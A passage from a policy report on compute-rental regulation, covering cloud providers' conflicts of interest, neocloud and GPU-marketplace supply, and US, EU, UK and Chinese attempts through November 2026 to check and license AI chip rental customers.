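An outside provider can check a developer's reports against its own record of chip-hours, but when Google supplies DeepMind, both sets of figures come from the same company. An identity check adds nothing, because everyone already knows who the customer is. Google's infrastructure staff are also unlikely to cut off a sister division against the wishes of their shared management. Extending a provider's duties to internal supply, as Heim and colleagues propose, would achieve little unless the government had its own inspectors or access to the usage records.

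Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and have also invested tens of billions of dollars in it. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through their cloud platforms, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. If either company suspended Anthropic's access, it would lose rent and commissions and reduce the value of its investment in Anthropic.

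But both companies also sell competing models, so they might welcome an excuse to slow Anthropic down. The prospectus warns investors about these conflicts of interest. A rule that lets providers judge whether a customer is dangerous could therefore make them too lenient or give them a pretext to suspend a competitor. It would be safer if the government decided when to suspend a large developer and the provider only carried out the order.

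One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026) puts CoreWeave's debt at about $46.9 billion in September 2026, so losing a customer of that size could threaten the company's survival. Microsoft also rents some of the capacity it gets from neoclouds to its own customers, and the neoclouds may not know who those customers are.

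Developers' dependence on rented compute can also help a regulator. A developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips has few alternative suppliers if it loses access, and the government has only a few large suppliers to inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic are also taking a growing share of the world's compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers that quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples would double their share in two and a half years. If they keep renting, rental rules will cover more of frontier AI development.

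### Neoclouds, marketplaces and compute trading

Neoclouds are numerous but unequal in size. The consultancy ABI Research (2026) counted 558 data centres run by neoclouds in 2025. Nine neoclouds rank among the world's 40 largest cloud providers, according to Synergy findings reported in ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. It reported third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion and more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power (CoreWeave, 2026).

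Neoclouds' total revenue is less clear. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts it at more than $25 billion for 2025, five times CoreWeave's revenue. That is hard to reconcile with CoreWeave's claim about its size. The mismatch may be partly because Synergy uses "neocloud" more broadly. Its list of fast-growing neoclouds, as reported in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Річний обсяг продажу світового хмарного ринку перевищив пів трильйона доларів* (2026, in Ukrainian), includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to models. The $25 billion is therefore a poor measure of chip rental alone.

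Rental prices rose quickly in 2026. IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, a total increase of 37.5%. Rents for its older chips rose by 30–50% in the same quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). CoreWeave's chief executive said that waiting buyers would take all its capacity. In such a market, a provider loses little by turning away a suspicious customer, because someone else will rent the chips, but it loses more when chips are plentiful.

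GPU marketplaces serve much smaller customers. On Vast.ai, owners list their machines and set the price, and renters choose a machine and load software onto it. RunPod has combined capacity from professional data centres with machines from smaller hosts. On Akash, customers post jobs, providers bid for them, and the leases are recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger without a central record keeper. No central company has to approve the deal, so it is less clear who would check identities.

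There are no reliable figures for how much compute these platforms supply. Most of their data-centre chips probably fall within the quarter of Nvidia's computing power that has no full breakdown. That quarter also includes neoclouds, national AI projects and companies such as Tesla, so the platforms' share of the world total must be small. The platforms also list gaming cards, which Epoch AI's totals leave out. Small hosts can work together to some extent. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) ran a test model with 75.8 billion parameters across three machines on the public internet.

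Brokers and exchanges also let people trade contracts for compute. A buyer can reserve chip-hours for next year and sell the reservation before using it. If the contract ends in delivery, its last holder needs an account with the provider, who can check the customer then. Other contracts settle in cash, with one side paying the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price. Nobody gets access to a chip through these contracts, so there is no usage to control. Checks therefore matter most when a customer receives access, however often the contract has changed hands.

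### Training a model and running one

Rental rules have the most influence over large training runs because only a few companies can supply the roughly 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Leading developers also use much of the compute they rent for research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least 66% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

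Running a finished model can take far less hardware. The weights have to fit in the chips' memory, and developers can shrink them by storing each number with fewer bits, usually at some cost in accuracy. For an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, the sum at 4 bits per parameter is:

10^12 × 4 bits = 4 × 10^12 bits

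4 × 10^12 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10^11 bytes = 500 GB

A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, 80 GB per chip. A 500 GB model leaves 140 GB for the software and the text the model is working on. A server with eight H200s, a later version with 141 GB per chip, can hold the same model at 8 bits.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Servers with eight H100s | Servers with eight H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
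| 16 | 2,000 GB | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 1 | 1 |

A server with eight H100s costs about $22 an hour to rent at the October 2026 neocloud price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. Its combined TPP is about 126,000, roughly 1% of the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule. At 40% utilisation, it would need almost 1,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

No threshold meant for frontier training will cover a customer who rents a single server to run a capable open-weight model. A government that wanted to know who runs these models would have to require checks on people who rent even one server, and anyone who could afford to buy a server would still avoid them. Developers of closed models keep the weights, so users have to go through the developer or one of its cloud partners, and either can close an account.

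Serving the public takes much more hardware. In 2025, OpenAI had around a billion users and devoted about half of its compute, some 870,000 H100-equivalents, to serving them. At that ratio, a service with a million users needs about 870 H100s, or 109 eight-chip servers. Renting them at $2.74 per chip per hour would cost roughly $21 million a year. Their combined TPP would be about 13.8 million, just above the threshold in the November rule. The ratio is only a rough guide, because it averages over many people who ask an occasional question. A service running software agents that work for hours would need far more compute per user.

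Even a service of that size doesn't need one large cluster, because each server can run its own copy of the model. The operator could rent the 109 servers from several providers, each of which would see only part of the total.

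## US attempts to regulate cloud customers, 2021 to October 2026

Between January 2021 and October 2026, two US presidents, the Commerce Department, Congress and California's legislature tried to make compute providers check on their customers, but few of the duties they wrote took effect. The drafters had to settle details that the research proposals left open, such as who counts as a provider, how soon a report is due and what happens to a firm that ignores the rule.

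### Why export controls did not cover rentals

According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, BIS has published several advisory opinions since 2009 that leave cloud services outside its authority. In the 2009 opinion, BIS reasoned that a company selling computing capacity sends its customer no controlled item, so the sale needs no export licence. The company would still need a licence to send controlled software to the customer, and it could not knowingly support a weapons programme.

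This position had few consequences until October 2022, when BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that could no longer import the chips could still legally rent them in another country. When BIS revised the chip rules in October 2023, it acknowledged that China might use rented capacity to undermine them. It did not restrict rentals, but it asked for comments, and Heim and Egan submitted theirs that December.

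The 2023 revision did close a related route by making licence requirements depend partly on where a buyer was headquartered. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia could no longer buy H100s without a licence, but it could still rent them from a local provider. IAPS calculates that the rentals reported so far could raise China's access to compute by at least 60% in 2026.

### Trump's 2021 order on foreign customers

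The first attempt to regulate cloud customers relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency, rather than on export law. The day before his first term ended, President Trump (2021), in Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks within 180 days. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could get the records, and it does not mention AI.

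The planned duty applied to every US provider of IaaS and covered every foreign person who opened or kept an account. It had no minimum for compute or spending, and it included free trials. Providers would record each customer's name, national identification number, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, along with the IP address and time of each login. Under the order's planned "special measures", the Commerce Department could also ban or restrict accounts for a particular foreigner, or for a whole country whose residents often used American servers for hacking.

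The department missed its July 2021 deadline. That September it asked the public for ideas and received 21 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), summarises them. Most commenters expected high costs. They said providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method but had no other common practice. Some doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers would get round them. Others warned that special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers.

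BIS made several concessions. It dropped the national identification number, although Trump's order had listed it among the records to keep. It let each provider design checks to suit its own risks, and offered exemptions to firms with good security practices. It also excluded foreign subsidiaries of US companies, which would have mattered for GPUs. An American cloud company could own a data centre in Singapore through a local subsidiary, which could rent out the chips without checking its customers unless it was reselling its parent's service.

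### Biden's order and the 2024 proposal

The reporting duty in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 concerned large models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers and file the same reports. The order temporarily defined such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre, with fast network links and a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second.

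The second condition was harder to meet than the first. At 16-bit precision, 10^20 operations a second takes about 100,000 H100s. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 32,000:

32,000 × 10^15 = 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second

That is about a third of the required speed. Using the chips' faster 8-bit rate would double the figure to 6.4 × 10^19, which is still too low. A foreign developer could have avoided the temporary definition by training for longer on a smaller cluster.

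Biden's order also required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, to report directly to the government. This covered private compute and American firms, which the duties on providers left out. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry, to make developers report. In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked Biden's order the following January, before BIS had finished the rule.

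Under the January 2024 proposal, every US provider, including American resellers, would write a customer identification programme, update it at least once a year and certify to BIS that it had done so. The provider would collect basic details from all customers but verify only foreign customers and any American customer who added a foreign beneficial owner to the account or resold the service to a foreigner. The definition of a beneficial owner matched Egan and Heim's. Providers would keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.

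Foreign resellers would need their own programmes. If a provider received evidence that a reseller had no working programme, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

A provider would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's large training run. The report would give the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any thefts in the previous four years. Providers rarely know all this, so they would have to ask the customer.

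The proposal set no numerical threshold for a large model. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed. This would have let BIS respond quickly to better training methods, but commenters had to judge the duty without knowing how many customers it would affect.

The duty to report depended on what the provider knew, and BIS defined knowledge broadly. It included awareness that something was highly likely, which investigators could infer if a provider had deliberately avoided the facts. A provider that had rented a customer 40,000 H100s for three months could hardly claim not to know that the customer was training a model.

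BIS also gave examples of who would have to report. If an American company trained a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building, the company, not the building's owner, would have to report. An American firm that invested in a foreign start-up and paid partly in cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe that the start-up would use them to train a large model. The second example would have applied to deals like those in which a cloud company invests in its own customer.

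The maximum civil penalty for a violation was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a training run that used $190 million of rented computing power, the maximum would be $380 million. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the rule would affect between 25 firms, counting only the main providers, and 1,837, counting every telecommunications reseller in the United States as well. Most of those resellers probably sell no cloud services. BIS's cost tables imply a starting cost of about $11,000 per firm and a yearly cost of roughly $10,000 to $82,000, excluding any work on foreign resellers. BIS assumed that a firm would open 100 to 1,000 foreign accounts a year and spend 20 minutes, or $39, checking each one. The largest cloud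 providers probably open far more accounts, although they could also automate much of the checking.

The proposal drew the objections about cost, privacy and legal authority that Heim et al. and Ramzanali describe. In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed rather than enacted. By then, the duties on foreign resellers and the AI reports had both lost their legal basis.

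### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a state version, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024. The bill was mainly about developers of large models, but it also placed duties on operators of computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. These duties applied whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model the bill covered, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

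The operator would have to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. It would have to repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much compute, and keep the records for seven years in case the state's attorney general asked for them. It would also need to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models, which the federal proposals did not require. SB 1047 also covered American customers, as Heim and colleagues had wanted.

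The $100 million condition would have made the duty depend on rental prices. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69.4 million H100-hours, so its cost falls below $100 million once an H100-hour costs less than:

100 ÷ 69.4 ≈ $1.44

At the neocloud price of $2.74 in October 2026, the run would still have counted. If prices had roughly halved, it would not have counted, even though the resulting model would be just as capable.

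California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected to regulating models by their size and cost, arguing that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. In his veto message he did not criticise the requirement that cluster operators check their customers, though it depended on the same size and cost thresholds. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which places safety and reporting duties on large developers but none on the operators of the clusters they rent.

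### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to export law with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, and required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. BIS justified this partly by citing reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

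Exceptions covered much of the ordinary trade. Companies in 18 close allies could buy chips largely without limits, and small orders elsewhere were exempt. BIS capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A data-centre company could exceed the cap if BIS approved it as a validated end user, which required it to meet security standards and report regularly. An American company with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.

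This gave BIS indirect influence over rentals. BIS could not require a licence for the rental itself, but it could attach conditions to the chips a provider wanted to import. A provider that had already bought its chips had less reason to worry about these conditions, unless it planned to expand.

The rule also introduced the first US export control on model weights, which covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations but not open-weight models. BIS told American providers to presume that a customer headquartered abroad would export the weights of such a model once training finished, so the provider could be helping with an unlicensed export. This got around the cloud gap because the control applied to the finished model, which moves abroad even though the chips stay where they are. The control did not cover customers who trained smaller models or only ran existing ones.

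Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The new administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend the dozens of countries outside the top group.

### Warning signs instead of rules

On the same day, BIS published guidance on the existing controls. In one document, it warned that a company might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider, or to help train a model, if it knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in a country such as China. This requirement still did not cover a Chinese company that rented chips to train an ordinary chatbot.

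Another document listed warning signs for chip sellers to watch for, including a buyer that had never ordered advanced chips before the October 2022 controls and a data centre that couldn't show it had enough power and cooling to run the chips. A seller that ignored such signs would find it harder to claim ignorance if the chips reached China. Most of the signs concerned the buyer of the hardware, and the guidance created no new duty to identify tenants.

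On 31 May 2026, BIS issued further guidance on the October 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad. The requirement still didn't cover a subsidiary that only rented chips.

### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

The first binding federal rule to require detailed checks on rental customers was part of a decision to allow more chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the near-automatic refusal of licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip had to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total sales of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, could not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States.

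An exporter that wanted this treatment had to provide information about who would use the chips remotely:

- It had to obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and send it to BIS. The procedures had to keep out military users, weapons programmes and organisations on the Entity List.
- It had to list all intended IaaS customers in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, or with parent companies there.
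- If the buyer rented out the chips, the exporter had to verify that the buyer would not pass on weights trained on them to anyone the application had not named, unless BIS agreed.
- It also had to verify that the buyer would not give a prohibited user remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

The last two conditions cover what happens to a model after the rental ends, which identity checks alone don't address. They are also the hardest to enforce. BIS promised to check the exporter's statements routinely, but an American exporter would find few traces if a Chinese data centre copied a customer's weights to someone else. The list of remote users describes the buyer's plans at the time of the application, but a cloud company's customers change every week.

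BIS estimated that the rule would lead to about 100 more licence applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork across all exporters. That is less than 20 minutes per application, so the estimate can't include the time a buyer would spend checking its tenants. The 2024 proposal had allowed about 20 minutes for every new foreign account.

The rule treats Chinese companies differently depending on where they put their chips. BIS reviews applications to send H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in China case by case, but applies a presumption of denial if the same company wants the chips for a data centre in Malaysia. The rule does not cover rentals from a Malaysian-owned provider, so renting is the easier choice for a Chinese developer that wants to use chips abroad.

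Nvidia has since told investors that it has stopped selling H200s licensed under the rule, according to Eastland's December 2026 Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The checks on remote users came with those licences, so they now apply to few new chips, if any.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress tried to remove the legal obstacle. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that this could disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies had built over nearly twenty years on the assumption that selling computing power was not an export.

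The bill would let BIS restrict rentals without specifying which ones. Under the House version, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS could act when use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. BIS would have to keep congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

The US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which four senators from both parties had introduced the month before, is narrower. The Secretary of Commerce would have to find that use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk". The bill's examples are training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, carries out cyberattacks automatically or deceives its human overseers. It covers only IaaS customers that are governments, companies or people from certain countries, including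 China. The power would expire after ten years.

The Senate bill's wording also leaves gaps. It defines remote access as access from outside the United States and from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition would not cover a Chinese company that worked through an office in California. It might not cover one that sent its engineers to the Malaysian data centre, depending on whether a court took "where the item is physically located" to mean the building or the country. It would also exclude access through a hosted model, because the customer does not rent raw computing capacity.

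The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach a separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that it includes provisions against Chinese companies' remote access to chips overseas, with the support of Senator Dave McCormick, lead sponsor of the Senate's remote access bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this year's was not yet law in early December.

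The prospect of a law affected business before Congress acted. Nvidia discussed the bill with its customers and warned that they could face legal action if Chinese companies used their chips. ABP Live, citing CNBC, adds that Nvidia indicated it would not sell to companies that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese customers. This private condition would still have let a provider rent 49% of its GPUs to Chinese customers.

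### Duties in the EU, the UK and China

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, regulates developers rather than the providers that rent chips to them. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. The threshold is a tenth of the usual American one, and a training run costing about $19 million at October 2026 neocloud prices would reach it. Developers must also document how much compute they used. The Act doesn't require cloud providers to report these customers or confirm the figure, although their billing records could provide an independent check.

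The EU's NIS2 Directive and the UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations require cloud companies to manage risks to their own systems and report serious incidents. Neither law requires them to find out whether a customer is training a large model.

China comes closer on identity, because its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to obtain users' real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration. The large Chinese cloud providers also ask for identity or company documents before renting out a server. These rules are meant to help the state control the internet, and they have no compute threshold. A Chinese provider may therefore know more about a small customer than an American provider does, but it has no duty to report a large training run.

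### Which duties took effect

| Measure | Main duty and who bore it | Threshold | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 and the 2024 proposal | US providers verify foreign customers | None | No final rule |
| Executive Order 14110, duties on providers | US providers report foreign customers' training runs | 10^26 operations on a cluster of 10^20 a second | Revoked in January 2025 |
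| Executive Order 14110, direct reports | Developers and cluster owners report to the government | 10^26 operations, or 10^20 a second | Some developers reported in 2024; revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Cluster operators identify large customers and can shut them down | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chip buyers accept security conditions; providers presume that weights will leave the country | National TPP caps; 10^26 operations for weights | Not enforced since May 2025 |
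| January 2026 H200 rule | Exporters list remote users and describe the buyer's KYC checks | Chips below 21,000 TPP | In force for licence applications |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS may require licences for remote access | None set | Passed by the House only |

Rulemaking procedure explains much of this record. Trump's 2021 order required the Commerce Department to propose its rule for public comment, which meant a notice, a draft, a cost analysis and a second round of comments before the rule could bind providers. The draft took three years to appear, and a new president took office a year later. Export rules are exempt from that process, so the January 2026 rule could take effect the day BIS published it. BIS could have enforced the AI Diffusion Rule almost as quickly, but it gave companies four months to prepare, and the next administration dropped the rule during that time.

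Legal authority was the other main obstacle. Export law allowed the fast procedure, but BIS read it as not covering rentals, and the emergency powers that did cover them required the slow procedure. The H200 rule avoided the problem because its conditions were part of a licence that the exporter needed anyway.

The two administrations also disagreed about the purpose of the controls. Biden's officials wanted to know who was training large models and to keep the biggest clusters in trusted countries. Trump's officials put more weight on selling American technology abroad, and dropped the training reports and the national caps. The plan for identity checks aimed at hackers formally remained because Trump had ordered them himself, but neither administration completed it.

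Five years of rule-making produced almost no evidence about how mandatory checks on cloud customers would work in the United States. No provider had to run the full programme that BIS designed, so nobody knows how many restricted customers it would have found or what it would have cost. In November 2026, BIS used the fast procedure to apply export controls to some rentals, without waiting for the Senate.

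## The US remote access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule that applies export controls to some rentals of AI chips in foreign data centres. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments and decides whether to change it. The comment period runs until mid-January 2027.

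The rule regulates remote access by controlling the supply of chips. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States that rents a large amount of computing power to companies from Macau, China or another D:5 country. If a data centre takes on such customers later, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, so the operator needs a licence.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes three ways Chinese companies could get computing power they couldn't lawfully buy: renting it, having chips diverted through another country, or designing their own chips and having a foreign factory make them. To counter diversion, the rule adds a licence requirement for five countries. It also gives factories fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip falls outside the controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)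 expects that change to disrupt chip designers in countries such as Israel unless the US government has already approved them.

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as evidence that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

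### Which rentals the rule covers

The main control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), BIS's rulebook. It applies when a data centre gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A covered company is one that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is.

The rule covers data centres in any foreign country, including close US allies. WilmerHale points out that section 744.24 has no exception for data centres that US companies run abroad. The rule does not cover chips installed in the United States, because they have not been exported. An American cloud company could therefore need a licence to serve a Chinese customer from Tokyo but not from Virginia.

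BIS adds together the computing power that all covered companies receive at a data centre, so several Chinese tenants count towards one total. It also combines the totals of linked data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A network connection is enough to link them. An operator that rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two linked sites would exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they rent to covered companies from the rest.

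The rule also covers indirect access. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it applies when a data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains a model for a covered company, helps it train one, or supplies it with models. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by paying a Singaporean firm to do the training. The wording on supplying models might also cover a developer that runs its own model abroad and sells the answers to Chinese users, a case the Senate's Remote Access Security Act would have left out.

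The rule exempts data centres from needing a licence for computing power that customers use only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover a system that generates new text, images, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations. A Chinese shopping site could rent 5,000 H100s abroad to rank products, but the exemption would not apply if it also used them to write product descriptions. The same chips can do both jobs, so the operator would have to trust the customer or find a way to monitor its work.

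### What 12 million TPP amounts to

National Law Review converts the threshold into numbers of chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia also sells the B300 in racks of 72, and four of those racks exceed the limit. This is a small installation by industry standards. 758 GPUs need about 1.1 megawatts at the power use CoreWeave reported for 2024, and in May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

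The threshold limits speed, not the total work a customer can do over time. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform:

758 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.03 × 10^17 FLOP a second

3.03 × 10^17 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year

That is almost 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, for about $18 million in rent at October 2026 neocloud prices.

A data centre could let a Chinese developer use 757 H100s all year without a licence, but would need a licence to rent the developer 800 for one week, which is about a fiftieth as much computing. BIS wants to prevent covered companies from running advanced models as well as training them, but 757 H100s could serve roughly 870,000 users at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of users to computing power.

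A limit on speed suits an export licence because the exporter has to decide whether it needs a licence before it ships the chips. It can add up the TPP in a planned contract, but it can't know how many FLOP the customer will perform.

The TPP threshold is also stricter on some new chips than on older ones. The B300 has 3.4 times the TPP of an H100 but is only a little over twice as fast at the 16-bit precision common in training, because Nvidia raised the chip's speed most at 4-bit precision, which determines its TPP. It takes 223 B300s to exceed the threshold, and they do about as much 16-bit work as 500 H100s. The threshold therefore favours Chinese customers who rent older chips for training, though 4-bit precision is useful for running finished models.

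### What a chip seller has to find out

Section 744.24 applies to an exporter that has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. To show that it lacked knowledge, the exporter must get information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

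Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to sell 2,000 H100s to an operator in Japan. The operator plans to rent 500 to a Chinese games company and 400 to a Singaporean start-up that trains models for a Chinese retailer. Together these customers would have access to about 14.2 million TPP, so the server maker would need a licence. If the operator mentioned only the games company, the total would appear to be 7.9 million TPP and the sale would seem to need no licence under section 744.24.

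BIS also expects data centres to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country, partly so that companies can't escape the rule through spin-offs. This check is broader than the headquarters test for the licence. It should identify a Singaporean start-up with a 30% Chinese shareholder, for example, but it is unclear whether the rule covers such a company. Jones Day summarises the rule as applying to companies that Chinese persons own or control, while most other law firms describe only the headquarters test. Operators with such customers have good reason to ask BIS for clarification.

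Exporters that don't need a licence must still warn the buyer that it has to follow BIS's KYC guidance, and that it will need BIS's permission if it later starts serving covered companies above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The warning makes it harder for a buyer to claim later that it didn't know the rules.

A company can't avoid the rule by building a chip into a foreign product. US export controls normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but a company can't use that exemption here if it knows of the prohibited use. BIS can also notify individual companies in writing that they need a licence for particular customers or destinations.

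BIS will review applications case by case and has not explained which factors it will consider. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting licences. Case-by-case review leaves BIS more discretion than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company buys chips for its own data centre in Malaysia.

### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

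A data centre that was already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies has to obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough, so a slow decision at BIS could leave a cooperative operator without a licence. Legal 500 lists this among the questions the rule leaves open.

WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would exempt an operator from, or define "significant", although BIS seems to mean 12 million TPP. The operator imported its chips before the rule existed and may have had the same Chinese tenant throughout, so the chips' use may not have changed.

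The threat of future restrictions matters most to operators that plan to buy more chips. An operator that has finished building and has a long contract with a Chinese customer might accept the risk. But BIS could also put it on the Entity List, which would make spare parts and support harder to get.

### Five countries with an extra licence requirement

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Several Southeast Asian countries had become leading importers of advanced chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or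 the president's national security adviser.

Buyers that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments to BIS every month. Each report must name every party to the transaction, each party's ultimate parent and any other end users, and give the destination, product, TPP, quantity and date. BIS would learn from this that an American cloud company had received 5,000 B300s in Malaysia, but not how many hours each tenant used them.

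A Malaysian-owned cloud company generally needs a licence even for a modest order, while an American competitor nearby needs only a report from its supplier. That gives American companies an advantage in the region, but section 744.24 still applies to them if they rent more than 12 million TPP to covered companies. The Malaysian company could need BIS's approval both for its order and for rentals above that threshold.

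When BIS reviews applications for the five countries, it considers how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. It also threatens consequences, including import restrictions and tighter chip controls, for any country that tolerates evasion. The United Arab Emirates gets better terms under rules from July 2026. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them.

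### Can BIS regulate a service?

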